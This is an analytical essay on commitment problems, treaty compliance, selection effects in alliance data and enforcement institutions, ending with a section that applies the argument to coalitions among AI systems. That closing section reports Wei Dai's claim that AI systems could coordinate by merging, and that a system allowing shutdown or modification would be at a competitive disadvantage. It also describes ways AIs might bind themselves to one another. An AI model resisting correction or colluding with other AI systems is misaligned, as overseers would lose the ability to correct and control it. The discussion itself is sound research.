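Some treaties have demanded more than anyone was ready to enforce, and their records are worse. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was perhaps the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time. It let the signatories convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, as did an Italian cruiser. Some of its terms were ambiguous, such as what counted as a fortification, but ambiguity does not explain why a navy would build a ship larger than it had announced.

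The international fisheries commissions set ambitious limits with weak enforcement, and compliance was poor. Many violators were rich countries that could have monitored their fleets but faced a commitment problem, since they saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the rules.

Members of the managerial school treated the rules on oil tankers as one of their best cases. From 1954 to 1978, the international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which made cheating easy to see, and compliance became almost perfect. Transparency clearly mattered, but ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case supports both sides, since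 inspectors would have struggled to detain the right ships without an easily checked rule, and that rule might have achieved little if ships had not faced detention.

Downs argues that the causes on the managerial list are often partly deliberate. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they cannot agree on a clear one and want a treaty to show for their work. A government's capacity to comply depends on how much money and attention it decides to devote to compliance. Low rates of punishment are also poor evidence that punishment doesn't matter, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

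Downs and colleagues chose their examples as counterexamples and do not claim they are typical. Most treaties require little of their members, so ambiguous terms and inability to comply could still explain most violations. Temptation could explain a larger share in treaties that require more.

### Cooperation missing from signed treaties

If the tariff model is even roughly right, some of the cooperation lost to mistrust is hidden in agreements that states signed and kept. Suppose ten pairs of states could each sustain a 50-point tariff cut if their promises were binding. Without binding promises, nine pairs settle for a 5-point cut and the tenth signs nothing. With the payoffs in the table, each state in the nine pairs loses 90 per period, and each state in the tenth loses 100. A researcher who searched the archives for missing treaties would find only the tenth pair, which accounts for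 about 11 percent of the total loss.

Some treaties are shallow because the parties wanted them that way. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders prefer modest penalties for breaking trade agreements. Leaders know that in a recession or after a technological breakthrough abroad, a threatened industry may offer them benefits for protection that outweigh what they would lose with voters. They want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat in such cases. These leaders would reject a way to make their promises unbreakable, even if it were free. The treaty is shallower than their citizens might like, but only partly because the governments mistrust each other.

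Stronger enforcement might also displace some existing cooperation. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts in which coercive sanctions seem to crowd out the parties' own reasons to keep their word, and explores whether the same could happen between states. If it does, stronger enforcement would deepen treaties that are now limited by weak punishment, but would weaken some that already work without it.

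## Can selection into war push the estimate the other way?

Screening and careful drafting both make alliances look dependable, and the conclusion in step 3 of the argument is that violation rates understate commitment problems. But a promise to defend an ally is counted only if someone attacks, and attackers choose their targets. Before the strong neighbour invades Arden, it will consider whether Brell would march. If the neighbour guesses well, it will leave dependable alliances alone and attack the others, which will make alliances look less dependable than they are.

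### How attackers choose

In 1995, Alastair Smith used selection into war to explain why real allies break more promises than his formal model predicts. Long reports Smith's argument that attackers pick the alliances they consider unreliable, so unreliable alliances are overrepresented among those tested in war.

A simplified version, with different notation from Smith's, puts the attacker's choice in the same form as the rule for trusting a partner. Suppose the neighbour gains v by attacking Arden if Brell stays at home, and loses l if Brell fights. If p is the chance that Brell stays at home, attacking pays on average when pv is greater than (1 − p)l, which means

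p > l/(v + l)

Arden signs only if p < b/(b + c), where b is the benefit of a kept promise and c is the harm from abandonment. An alliance is therefore tested in war only if it is reliable enough for Arden to sign but unreliable enough for an adversary to attack.

With b = 1 and c = 3, states sign when p is below 25 percent. If p is spread evenly and wars occur at random, allies break 12.5 percent of their promises. If the neighbour stands to gain four times what it might lose, it attacks only when p is above 20 percent, and the historian finds that allies broke 22.5 percent of their promises. If it stands to gain only as much as it might lose, it attacks only when p is above 50 percent. No state signed an alliance with p that high, so there are no wars from which to calculate a violation rate.

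Attackers' choice of targets nearly doubles the violation rate in this example, but the rate stays well below the 50 percent for all possible partners. It cannot exceed 25 percent, because attackers can choose only among alliances that governments were willing to sign. The rate can exceed that of the whole pool only if some alliances are much less reliable than their members expected. That can happen if the attacker waits for a coup or some other change after the signing.

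In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, Smith (1996) estimated how reliable alliances were and used the estimates to study how states behave in conflicts. He found that states considered reliability when deciding whether to get involved. For example, states with unreliable allies were more likely to surrender if attacked.

This supports the idea that governments can tell good allies from bad ones, which attackers would also need to do. But some unreliable alliances are not counted because the country under attack surrenders. If Arden gives in at once because it doesn't trust Brell, the fighting may never reach the 500 battle deaths that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data require, and Brell's worthless promise would go unrecorded.

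### Crises that never start

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes a similar problem in research on military threats. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They judged that the defender's threat worked in 34, or 59 percent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the cases and accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. They discarded most of the others for lack of evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight.

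Both pairs used the same definition of success, so they seemed to disagree only about how to read the history. Fearon thinks selection explains much of the gap. A challenger that expects resistance usually doesn't start a crisis. Those that start one anyway want something badly enough to risk war, and another threat seldom stops them. If a researcher keeps only the cases with credible threats, most threats in the sample will fail, even if credible threats prevent many crises.

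Under the attacker's rule, the neighbour attacks an alliance with a 10 percent chance of failing only if it stands to gain more than nine times what it might lose. If the chance of failure is 60 percent, it attacks even when the possible gain is just over two-thirds of the possible loss.

Dependable alliances that are attacked therefore probably face enemies that are confident of winning or unusually determined. Long quotes Leeds's remark that the leader of a minor power may find it particularly appealing to stay out of a war that its side is likely to lose. An ally that would have fought in nine out of ten possible wars might thus fight in a smaller share of the wars that actually happen, which would raise the violation rate even among dependable alliances.

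### The dispute over whether alliances deter

Smith's explanation assumes that attackers pay attention to alliances. Political scientists disagree about whether alliances prevent attacks on average. In 2011 Johnson and Leeds found that a state was 20 percent less likely to be attacked by a particular challenger if it had a defence pact that would apply against that challenger.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, looked at ten-year periods, recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often it was in conflict before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), they found that new alliances were associated with more militarised disputes and more wars between 1816 and 1945, and with fewer disputes but no fewer wars after 1945. These results mostly favour the "steps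 to war" view that alliances alarm rivals and make conflict more likely.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that the deterrent effect they found survives many of Kenwick and colleagues' changes to the research design. They argued that the one change that matters may suit a test of the steps-to-war view but does not suit a test of deterrence.

Comparisons of conflict before and after an alliance are hard to interpret because states often seek allies when they expect trouble, so conflict can increase after they sign even if the alliance makes them safer. Kenwick and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown causation. The bias can also go the other way. Benson and Smith (a different Smith) point out in *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) that a rival can see an alliance coming and may attack to block the shift in power. Conflict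 then peaks before the signing, which makes the alliance look more peaceful than it is. If the attack succeeds, the alliance may never form, so the record contains no promise.

Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to argue that both sides of the debate included cases that cannot distinguish provocation from deterrence. When he reanalysed their data, he found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke conflict only between sides with no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it where there is such a history.

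Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, modelled alliance formation and subsequent attacks together to allow for influences on both that are hard to measure, such as a rival's intentions and an ally's perceived reliability. He estimated that a defence pact reduced the risk of attack by 1.6 percent, with an interval from a 5.3-point fall to a 1.6-point rise. He concluded that alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks.

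However, Campbell's figure is a difference between two probabilities, while the 20 percent he compares it with appears to be a proportional fall. If a state has a 0.5 percent chance of attacking another in a given year, a 20 percent fall is only a tenth of a percentage point, well inside his interval. The method also requires a variable that affects alliances but does not directly affect attacks. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that governments under pressure to spend more at home seek allies so they can spend less on defence. He allowed for income and civil war, but high infant mortality may still indicate a weak state, which is a tempting target. His result leaves the size of the effect uncertain and does not show that it is zero.

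The debate was still unsettled when Williams's textbook chapter *Alliances and War* cited a 2025 study as the latest attempt to resolve it. Williams's own simple test, covering 1816 to 2014, found no significant effect. He attributes this to his broad measure of alliances, which included pacts that could not have applied to the challenger, and recommends studying when alliances deter rather than whether they do.

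For the violation rate, alliances' average effect on attacks matters less than whether attackers treat reliable and unreliable alliances differently. Selection could be very strong even if the average effect were zero, because reliable alliances might prevent attacks while unreliable ones invite them. There would be no selection if every alliance prevented attacks equally well, however large the average effect. There is some evidence that attackers do distinguish between alliances. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Johnson, Leeds and Wu in which both characteristics mattered for deterrence, though an ally's strength is not the same as its willingness to fight.

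### How far attackers can tip the count

In the example of 100 partnerships, leaders formed 32 sound coalitions and, by mistake, 12 shaky ones. A sound coalition has a 10 percent chance of breaking if tested, and a shaky one has a 60 percent chance. Suppose attackers challenge 10 percent of the sound coalitions and 50 percent of the shaky ones, and every challenge leads to war. On average, wars then test 3.2 sound and 6 shaky coalitions, and about 3.9 of these 9.2, or 43 percent, break. The rate would have been 23.6 percent if wars had tested coalitions at random and 40 percent if all 100 partnerships had formed and been tested, so the attackers' choices more than offset the effect of screening.

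The result depends on how much more often attackers challenge shaky coalitions than sound ones, which in this case is five times as often. Challenge rates of 2 percent for sound coalitions and 10 percent for shaky ones would mean fewer wars but the same violation rate.

The two selection effects cancel exactly when attackers favour shaky coalitions as strongly as leaders favoured sound ones. Leaders who judge partnerships correctly 80 percent of the time accept 80 percent of sound ones and 20 percent of shaky ones, a ratio of four to one. If attackers then challenge shaky coalitions four times as often as sound ones, the coalitions that face war have the same mix as the original pool, and the violation rate is 40 percent. If leaders are right 90 percent of the time, the effects cancel only if attackers challenge shaky coalitions nine times as often.

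| How often attackers challenge shaky coalitions | Violation rate if leaders are right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as sound ones | 29.6% | 23.6% | 17.1% |
| Twice as often | 38.1% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| Four times as often | 46% | 40% | 30% |
| Five times as often | 48.1% | 42.6% | 32.7% |
| Nine times as often | 52.6% | 48.6% | 40% |

Other assumptions can also move the result in either direction. If half of the challenged members of shaky coalitions surrender without a war, the 43 percent falls to about 34 percent. If instead sound coalitions break 25 percent of the time, because only the most determined enemies attack them, the figure rises to about 48 percent.

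In the real alliance data, attackers had plenty of room to choose. In Storm's figures, wars tested about 34 of the 178 defence alliances in force after 1945, and allies broke 37 of 43 promises, or 86 percent. If attackers had found every unreliable alliance and all the untested ones would have held, only about 16 percent of the 178 would have been unreliable. Before 1945, wars tested about 55 of 104 alliances and allies broke 39 percent of their promises, so the same assumption gives about 21 percent.

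This calculation is rough because one alliance can face several tests, and the assumption is too generous to the untested alliances. Still, the apparent collapse in reliability after 1945 could partly reflect attackers testing a smaller, less reliable set of alliances. Kenwick and colleagues found that new alliances were associated with fewer disputes after 1945, which fits this explanation but doesn't show which alliances attackers avoided.

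### Why the standard correction can mislead

Heckman's method and its relatives correct for how cases entered a sample, but they may not remove the attackers' influence, because the weakness Signorino found when actors choose their partners strategically also applies to attackers. An attacker who thinks ahead weights its payoffs by the chance that the ally will fight, so the results can follow a curve that the standard model's weighted sum cannot reproduce.

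Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of an attack equals the chance that the ally will break its promise.

| Chance that the ally would fight | Chance of an attack | Attack, and the ally fights | Attack, and the ally stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% |

The chance that a kept promise enters the record rises with reliability and then falls, because the most reliable allies are rarely called on. A researcher who expected reliable allies to produce more kept promises would rate the allies in the first and last rows as equally reliable. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found the same kind of pattern in data on real deterrence crises, where many factors raised the chance of war over part of their range and lowered it over another.

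Signorino's remedy is to build the attacker's calculation into the statistical model. In his simulations this worked fairly well even when the model ignored the hidden correlations that the standard method corrects for. But the researcher has to know what game the states are playing and where it starts. As Signorino notes, some earlier choice always led to the first decision in the model. For alliances, the decision to attack follows the decisions to negotiate and sign, so a model that begins with the attack will miss the screening at those earlier stages.

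### What remains of step 3

Screening alone therefore does not mean that observed violation rates are too low. That depends on whether governments judge their partners better than attackers later judge the alliances, and the accuracy of both judgments is hard to measure. Before 1945, wars tested about half of all defence alliances, so attackers' choices probably affected the count less, and the observed violation rate may well be too low. Since 1945, it seems more likely to be too high.

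The claim that mistrust deprives states of valuable coalitions still holds, because it doesn't depend on the violation rate. Even if the two selection effects cancel exactly, so that the violation rate matches that of the whole pool, the 56 rejected partnerships still never formed. Likewise, the evidence that governments avoid risky promises and limit the ones they make concerns what happens before any attack.

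Because attackers select their targets, binding promises can also deter attacks. Suppose the 12 shaky coalitions are shaky because of commitment problems, and a commitment technology makes them as dependable as the sound ones. If attackers then treat them like sound coalitions, the average number of attacks on these 12 falls from 6 to 1.2. If the cause is instead conflicting interests, their members would refuse to bind themselves, and attackers would have no reason to attack them less often.

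## Did new cooperation appear when promises became easier to enforce?

According to step 4 of the argument, actors who could bind themselves would form many coalitions that have never existed. Nobody has yet had a perfect way to do this, but governments have sometimes built stronger courts, stricter treaty procedures or better ways to catch cheats. The effects of those changes give some idea of what a stronger commitment device would do.

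If mistrust was limiting cooperation, better enforcement should lead to more agreements, deeper ones, or both, but the violation rate may hardly change. Suppose governments will sign a treaty only if its chance of failing is no more than 10 percent, which restricts them to tariff cuts of 10 points. A new court then deters cheating, so that a 10-point treaty would fail only 2 percent of the time. Governments may now sign a 30-point treaty, which fails 10 percent of the time. The failure rate is the same as before the court opened, although the cuts are three times as deep.

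A fair test therefore has to look at what people agreed to do. It also has to separate the effect of enforcement from other changes at the time, which is harder.

### The World Trade Organization

Until 1995, governments brought trade disputes to panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Either party, even the loser, could veto the panel's report, and members used sanctions only once in the GATT's history. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule, so its members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser neither withdraws the offending measure nor pays compensation, the winner may retaliate.

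The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, also produced more demanding trade commitments. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have gone so far if the new procedure had not made exploitation less likely. They see a similar pattern in Europe, where member states gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish violations while deepening their union through the Maastricht Treaty.

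The timing fits step 4 but does not isolate the effect of enforcement. The commitments and the procedure came out of the same negotiations, so no group of countries accepted one without the other. Governments that had already decided on freer trade may have wanted a strong procedure to protect it. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have inspired more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined, particularly in trade.

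Enforcement also changed less than the rules did. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. Some scholars think this pressure persuaded other governments to accept the WTO's procedure. If they are right, the WTO partly replaced enforcement by one powerful country with enforcement open to every member.

The procedure lost much of its force in December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, until too few members remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The body still had no members in 2025, when the United States raised many tariffs far above the ceilings it had accepted in earlier negotiations.

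If strong enforcement had made deep commitments possible, weaker enforcement should lead to more violations and fewer new agreements with demanding terms. The American tariffs fit that prediction, but the United States had disabled the appeals process because it objected to the Appellate Body's rulings. A declining willingness to be bound could explain both the loss of appeals and the tariffs. Other members' response is more informative. In 2020 the European Union, China and several others agreed to use arbitration among themselves in place of the missing appeals. Governments that wanted binding rulings thus rebuilt most of the enforcement system by agreement, while the United States stayed out.

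### Courts and trade between firms

Firms make far more promises than governments do, and courts enforce them much better in some countries than in others. Anderson and Marcouiller (1999), in *Trade, Insecurity, and Home Bias*, modelled a market in which courts enforce contracts only some of the time. An exporter first pays to bring goods to a foreign buyer. If the contract then proves unenforceable, they renegotiate, and the buyer can ignore what the exporter has already spent. High-cost exporters foresee this and stay out of the market, so weak courts act like a hidden tariff. Weak courts also screen out these exporters, who therefore never suffer a broken contract.

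Anderson and Marcouiller tested the idea on the 1996 imports of 48 countries. They measured security with a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 3,000 participants rated how well their country's legal system enforced commercial contracts and how impartial and transparent its economic policies were. They controlled for income, population, distance, tariffs, and shared borders and languages.

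An earlier version of *Insecurity and the Pattern of Trade* (2002) estimates that a country would import about 35 percent more if its contract enforcement rating rose from the average of the twelve lowest-rated countries to that of the twelve highest. If seven Latin American countries had matched the European Union's ratings for contract enforcement and economic policymaking, their imports would have been 34 percent higher, with contract enforcement alone accounting for a rise of about 21 percent. Abolishing their tariffs would have raised imports by 30 percent. The published version more cautiously concludes that inadequate institutions constrain trade as much as tariffs do.

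All the data come from one year, so they do not show any country's courts improving. Countries with good courts also tend to be rich, and a statistical control for income may not capture everything else that rich countries share. Executives in countries with thriving trade may think better of their courts.

*Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade* (Nunn 2007) avoided some of these problems by comparing industries within countries. Suppose a supplier builds a mould for a part that only one carmaker uses. Once the supplier has paid for the mould, the carmaker can demand a lower price. A supplier that foresees this will invest too little unless a court will enforce the original price. Weak courts should therefore do the most harm to industries that depend on customised parts.

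For each of 222 industries, Nunn calculated the share of inputs that have neither an organised exchange nor a published reference price, a sign that the supplier would struggle to find another buyer. The share was 2 percent in flour milling and 98 percent in car manufacturing. He then estimated

ln x_ic = α_i + α_c + β₁z_iQ_c + β₂h_iH_c + β₃k_iK_c + ε_ic

x_ic is what country c exports in industry i, z_i is the share of the industry's inputs that are customised, and Q_c is the quality of the country's courts. The next two terms are the equivalent terms for skilled labour and capital, and ε_ic is the unexplained remainder. α_c absorbs anything that makes a country export more of everything, such as its location, and α_i absorbs anything that makes an industry's exports larger everywhere. If β₁ is positive, countries with better courts export relatively more of the goods that need customised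 inputs.

In Nunn's data on 146 countries, those with court quality above the median earned 63 percent of their export income from industries that rely heavily on customised inputs, compared with 40 percent for the others. Court quality explained more of the pattern of trade than capital and skilled labour combined. The estimates imply that Thailand's computer exports would have risen from $2.83 billion to $6.97 billion a year if its courts had been as good as Taiwan's.

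Causation could also run the other way, because a country that makes cars and computers has more reason to maintain good courts. Nunn therefore used the origins of countries' legal systems to predict the quality of their courts, and separately matched countries with British common law to countries with French civil law. The estimated effect stayed about the same. These results are stronger evidence than simply comparing countries would provide, although he acknowledges that legal origins may affect trade in other ways.

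The effect was almost twice as large in industries that use many different inputs. A firm that needs only a few inputs can make them itself instead of relying on suppliers. Making promises easier to enforce adds less where people already have a workable substitute for trust.

Nunn's main estimate also leaves out the cases closest to unformed coalitions, the 8,418 of 32,412 possible country-industry pairings that had no exports. He mentions that countries with better courts were more likely to export at all in industries that depend on customised inputs, but he did not pursue this. The country term, α_c, also prevents the estimate from showing whether good courts raise a country's total trade, since a country might sell more cars but less flour. Court quality explained only about 2 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for country and industry. Good courts seem to bring about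 more demanding partnerships, but this evidence does not show that they lead to vastly more cooperation overall.

### Debt tribunals in India

India offers a cleaner test because enforcement changed at different times in different states. Under a 1993 law, the government opened special tribunals to help banks recover overdue loans, but only for claims above one million rupees. *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* (Visaria 2009) uses one large bank's records to compare loans above and below that threshold, before and after a tribunal opened. Delinquency fell by 28 percent, and interest rates on larger loans also fell.

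A boom in one state would probably have helped small and large borrowers alike, so the design separates the effect of enforcement from that of most other causes. It could still mislead if something else had favoured large borrowers in the states that got tribunals early. The violation rate did change here, probably because many borrowers had already taken out their loans and could not renegotiate them to suit the new tribunals.

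In a follow-up, *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, von Lilienfeld-Toal, Mookherjee and Visaria (2012) used records of many firms over time and found that the reform expanded credit for wealthy borrowers and reduced it for small ones. Their explanation is that banks have limited money to lend. For example, a bank might lend 60 to large firms and 40 to small ones. Once it can seize assets more easily, large firms can borrow 80 because they have more assets to pledge. Competition for the bank's money raises interest rates, and only 20 is left for small firms. If each small firm borrows little, the number of loans falls even though every promise has become more reliable.

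Anderson and Marcouiller (1997), in *Trade and Security, I*, found a similar possibility in a model of trade threatened by theft, where better security changes prices in ways that sometimes harm producers in large poor countries. Step 4 counts the coalitions that binding promises would create, but some of them may replace existing coalitions.

### Why a firmer deal can be harder to reach

Even parties that trust a deal to hold must first agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that stronger prospects of enforcement can make this harder. In his model, two states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then decide, at every moment, whether to keep it. They have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect every possible deal to collapse, but they have reason to bargain hard over the terms once they expect deals to last.

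Suppose the states would share a benefit of 1 a year. Cheating brings a state a per the year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends and each state loses c a year. If s is the smaller of the two shares, r the rate at which the states discount future benefits, and Δ the time needed to detect cheating, a deal will hold when

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − s)]

Slow detection rules out lopsided deals first, because the side with the smaller share has the least to lose by cheating. With a = 2, c = 1 and r = 10 percent, the condition gives these results:

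| Time needed to detect cheating | Deals that will hold |
|---|---|
| 7 years | none |
| 6.5 years | those that give each side at least 43 percent |
| 5 years | those that give each side at least 18 percent |
| 4 years or less | any division |

These times are unrealistically long because the figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Better detection makes cooperation possible and also widens the range of terms the states can disagree about.

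Fearon then supposes that only two deals are available, one better for each side, and that each state waits for the other to give way. As an illustration, suppose each state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers and 0 from the other, and loses 5 a year while there is no deal. A permanent advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 today if both states discount the future at 10 percent a year, and 50 if they discount it at 2 percent. Each state loses about 5 from a year's delay in either case, so the more the states care about the future, the longer they are willing to wait. With these numbers, the average delay is 1/(10r), where r is the discount rate. That is one year at 10 percent, two years at 5 percent and five years at 2 percent.

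How long the deal is expected to last matters in the same way. If it will last only two years, the better terms are worth less than 2 in total, so nobody would hold out for a year to get them. A commitment technology that made two-year deals permanent could therefore delay some agreements that governments now reach quickly.

These delays come from the slowest of several possible outcomes in the model, and in others one side gives way immediately. States can also usually offer compromises, and Fearon concedes that it is unclear from bargaining theory whether greater patience would then cause more delay. In talks among many states, the threat of exclusion can discourage holding out. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany used this threat by raising the prospect of their own free trade area.

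The Uruguay Round seems to fit the model. American negotiators worked under deadlines set by Congress, but the United States and the European Community let them pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Talks collapsed in Brussels in late 1990, and the governments missed another deadline in June 1993. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. If so, the prospect of enforcement may have delayed the deeper commitments it made possible.

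Spy satellites are a closer parallel to a new commitment technology. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors onto its territory, and American governments argued that they could not enforce arms agreements without inspections. The refusal was itself partly a commitment problem, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not trust American inspectors not to spy. A ban on all nuclear tests stalled over inspections, but in 1963 the two sides banned tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance. Satellites then let the two sides monitor each other's missile launchers, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced agreements in 1972.

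This sequence fits step 4's prediction that easier detection leads to agreements that were out of reach before. But once satellites made detection easier, the main obstacle was the terms, such as which missiles to count and how many each side could have. The resulting launcher limits were shallow. Relations between the superpowers were also changing, so this single case cannot show how much the satellites contributed.

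Fearon also questions whether mistrust prevents a great deal of cooperation. If leaders were giving up large benefits because they could not enforce agreements, they should be unhappy about it and looking for better enforcement. The Uruguay Round's negotiators did strengthen enforcement, but when President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, backed the plan mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control.

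### What binding promises leave in place

Making promises easier to enforce does not help states when no deal would benefit both, but this situation is easy to confuse with a dispute over how to divide the gains from a deal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with the Soviet Union. If so, better monitoring would not have produced a treaty. Fearon points to a 1955 memorandum in which Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up the race indefinitely. On this reading, both sides would have gained from a deal, but American officials expected better terms if they waited.

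Binding promises do not reveal how badly each side needs a deal, either. In another version of Fearon's model, each state knows its own yearly loss from having no deal, but knows only that the other's is somewhere between 1 and 2. A state with a loss of c holds out for

t = (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))]

States wait to prove that they can manage without a deal. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that loses 2 a year without one gives way at once, one that loses 1.5 waits about four years, and one that loses 1.1 waits about 17. Fearon puts the average delay at roughly 1/r, or about ten years, but that appears to be how long the more stubborn state would wait. Agreement comes when the less stubborn state gives way, after about three years on average. Both states go without a deal for those years even though they trust the eventual deal completely.

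Some governments will also refuse to bind themselves because they cannot foresee their own needs. Suppose a government gains 4 from keeping a promise in a normal year and loses 10 from keeping it in a crisis, and a crisis occurs in three years out of ten. If the government can break the promise during a crisis without penalty, it gains 2.8 a year on average. If the promise is unbreakable, it loses 0.2 a year on average and will not sign. The parties could write an exception for crises, but they would need a reliable way to tell whether one had occurred. They could instead agree to renegotiate at intervals, as some international agreements provide, but then they would have to bargain over the terms again.

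A negotiator could also use the technology to bind itself to a demand. If Arden makes it impossible for itself to accept less than 60 percent of the gains from a pact, Brell may have to settle for 40. If both bind themselves to 60 percent at the same time, no division satisfies them, and they lose a pact that would have benefited both.

Finally, rivals can also make binding promises. Suppose Arden and Brell use the technology to form a pact strong enough to deter their neighbour. The neighbour can then form a binding pact with a potential ally it has never trusted to fight, and threaten Arden and Brell again. Two coalitions now exist where there were none, as step 4 predicts, but Arden may be no safer than before, and an attack on it would bring four states into the war.

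## Does the argument apply to coalitions among AI systems?

States and firms made nearly all the promises in the evidence so far. Step 5 extends the argument to AI systems, which may gain ways to bind themselves that no government has had. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, made this claim in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He thinks AI systems will probably be able to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals.

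Dai argued that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so working to preserve human laws for that purpose would probably be futile. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people could live comfortably alongside far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace under the same laws that protected people. Dai also argued that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it would be at a competitive disadvantage, because it could not merge with one that doesn't. Weaker commitments face a similar obstacle, because other systems have little reason to rely on what a system promises today if its developer can retrain it next month.

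### How an AI system might bind itself

Suppose Arden and Brell are AI systems, and Arden fears that Brell will stay out of its war. If Arden can read the code that will decide what Brell does, it can check in advance whether Brell will fight. This assumes that Arden understands the code, and that Brell cannot change it later or act through some other program. The two could instead build a successor designed to defend them both and hand over their resources to it. Brell would then have no army to hold back, but both sides must be able to check the successor and whether either has kept resources hidden. They could also merge into one agent that gives weight to both sets of goals, so neither could abandon the other. To merge, each must be able to read the other's true goals, and they must agree on the weights.

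Whether a merged agent would defend both sides depends on how it weights their goals. In an earlier example, help in a war raised the attacked side's payoff by 10 and lowered the helper's by 4. If a merged agent gives Arden's goals weight w and Brell's 1 − w, it will use Brell's resources to save Arden when 10w − 4(1 − w) is positive, so w must be above 4/14, or about 29 percent. The same threshold applies to Brell's weight. Any split that gives each side more than 29 percent secures mutual defence, but Arden and Brell would still want different splits, because the weights also govern everything else the merged agent does. Bargaining over the split could cause delay, as it does between states, and *The Commitment Races problem* warns that a rush to commit first can end in disaster.

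*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program, from 2004, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies therefore cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect.

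A more flexible program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. If the permitted proofs are long enough, two copies of this program both find one and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. An opponent cannot exploit this program as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

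*Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes have problems when the parties cannot inspect all of the code or can change it afterward. The first problem is severe for language models, because their behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of rules.

One way around this is to check an agent's actions instead of its code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a system in which software controls an agent's access to tools. To use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will still hold. If the proof is wrong, the software blocks the action and explains why. If the agent never proves that it has finished the job, the contract ends, for instance with a refund at the deadline. The guarantees cover any agent, whatever its goals, but they rest on assumptions about its surroundings and apply only to what it does through the checked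 tools.

Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, surveyed mechanisms that several advanced AI systems might use to make commitments credible, and the practical problems with them. She looks for mechanisms that work for a wide range of promises and do not depend much on how a particular system is built. Many ordinary promises are credible only because of local circumstances. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems safer than lending it to a stranger because siblings will deal with each other again. Alliances are often similar, since a shared enemy can make one promise credible and do nothing for another. An AI system that could make only promises of this kind would be in much the same position as a state.

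### What the human record adds

The historical record of human alliances is weak evidence about actors who can bind themselves to their promises. Coalitions that people could not form without binding promises are missing from the record, and those are the ones that would show what such promises can achieve. Allies have broken about a third of the promises that wars tested, which could suggest that large coalitions among actors with different aims are fragile, but the selection argument weakens this objection to Dai. For the same reason, a record of reliable alliances would not show that binding promises add little.

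The argument is not evidence that AI systems will be able to bind themselves. It also doesn't show that their interests will leave room for a deal, since the historical record looks the same whether mistrust or conflicting interests kept coalitions from forming. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance that AI systems would form much larger coalitions than people do should still put it at about 30 percent after learning that the relevant human cases are missing. The argument only removes a reason to lower that estimate.

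Human behaviour may also be a poor guide to AI systems that cannot make binding commitments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people. Cooperation rates in human studies of the prisoner's dilemma range from 20 to 50 percent, but every model either cooperated far more often than people or never cooperated.

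### Will the ability arrive gradually?

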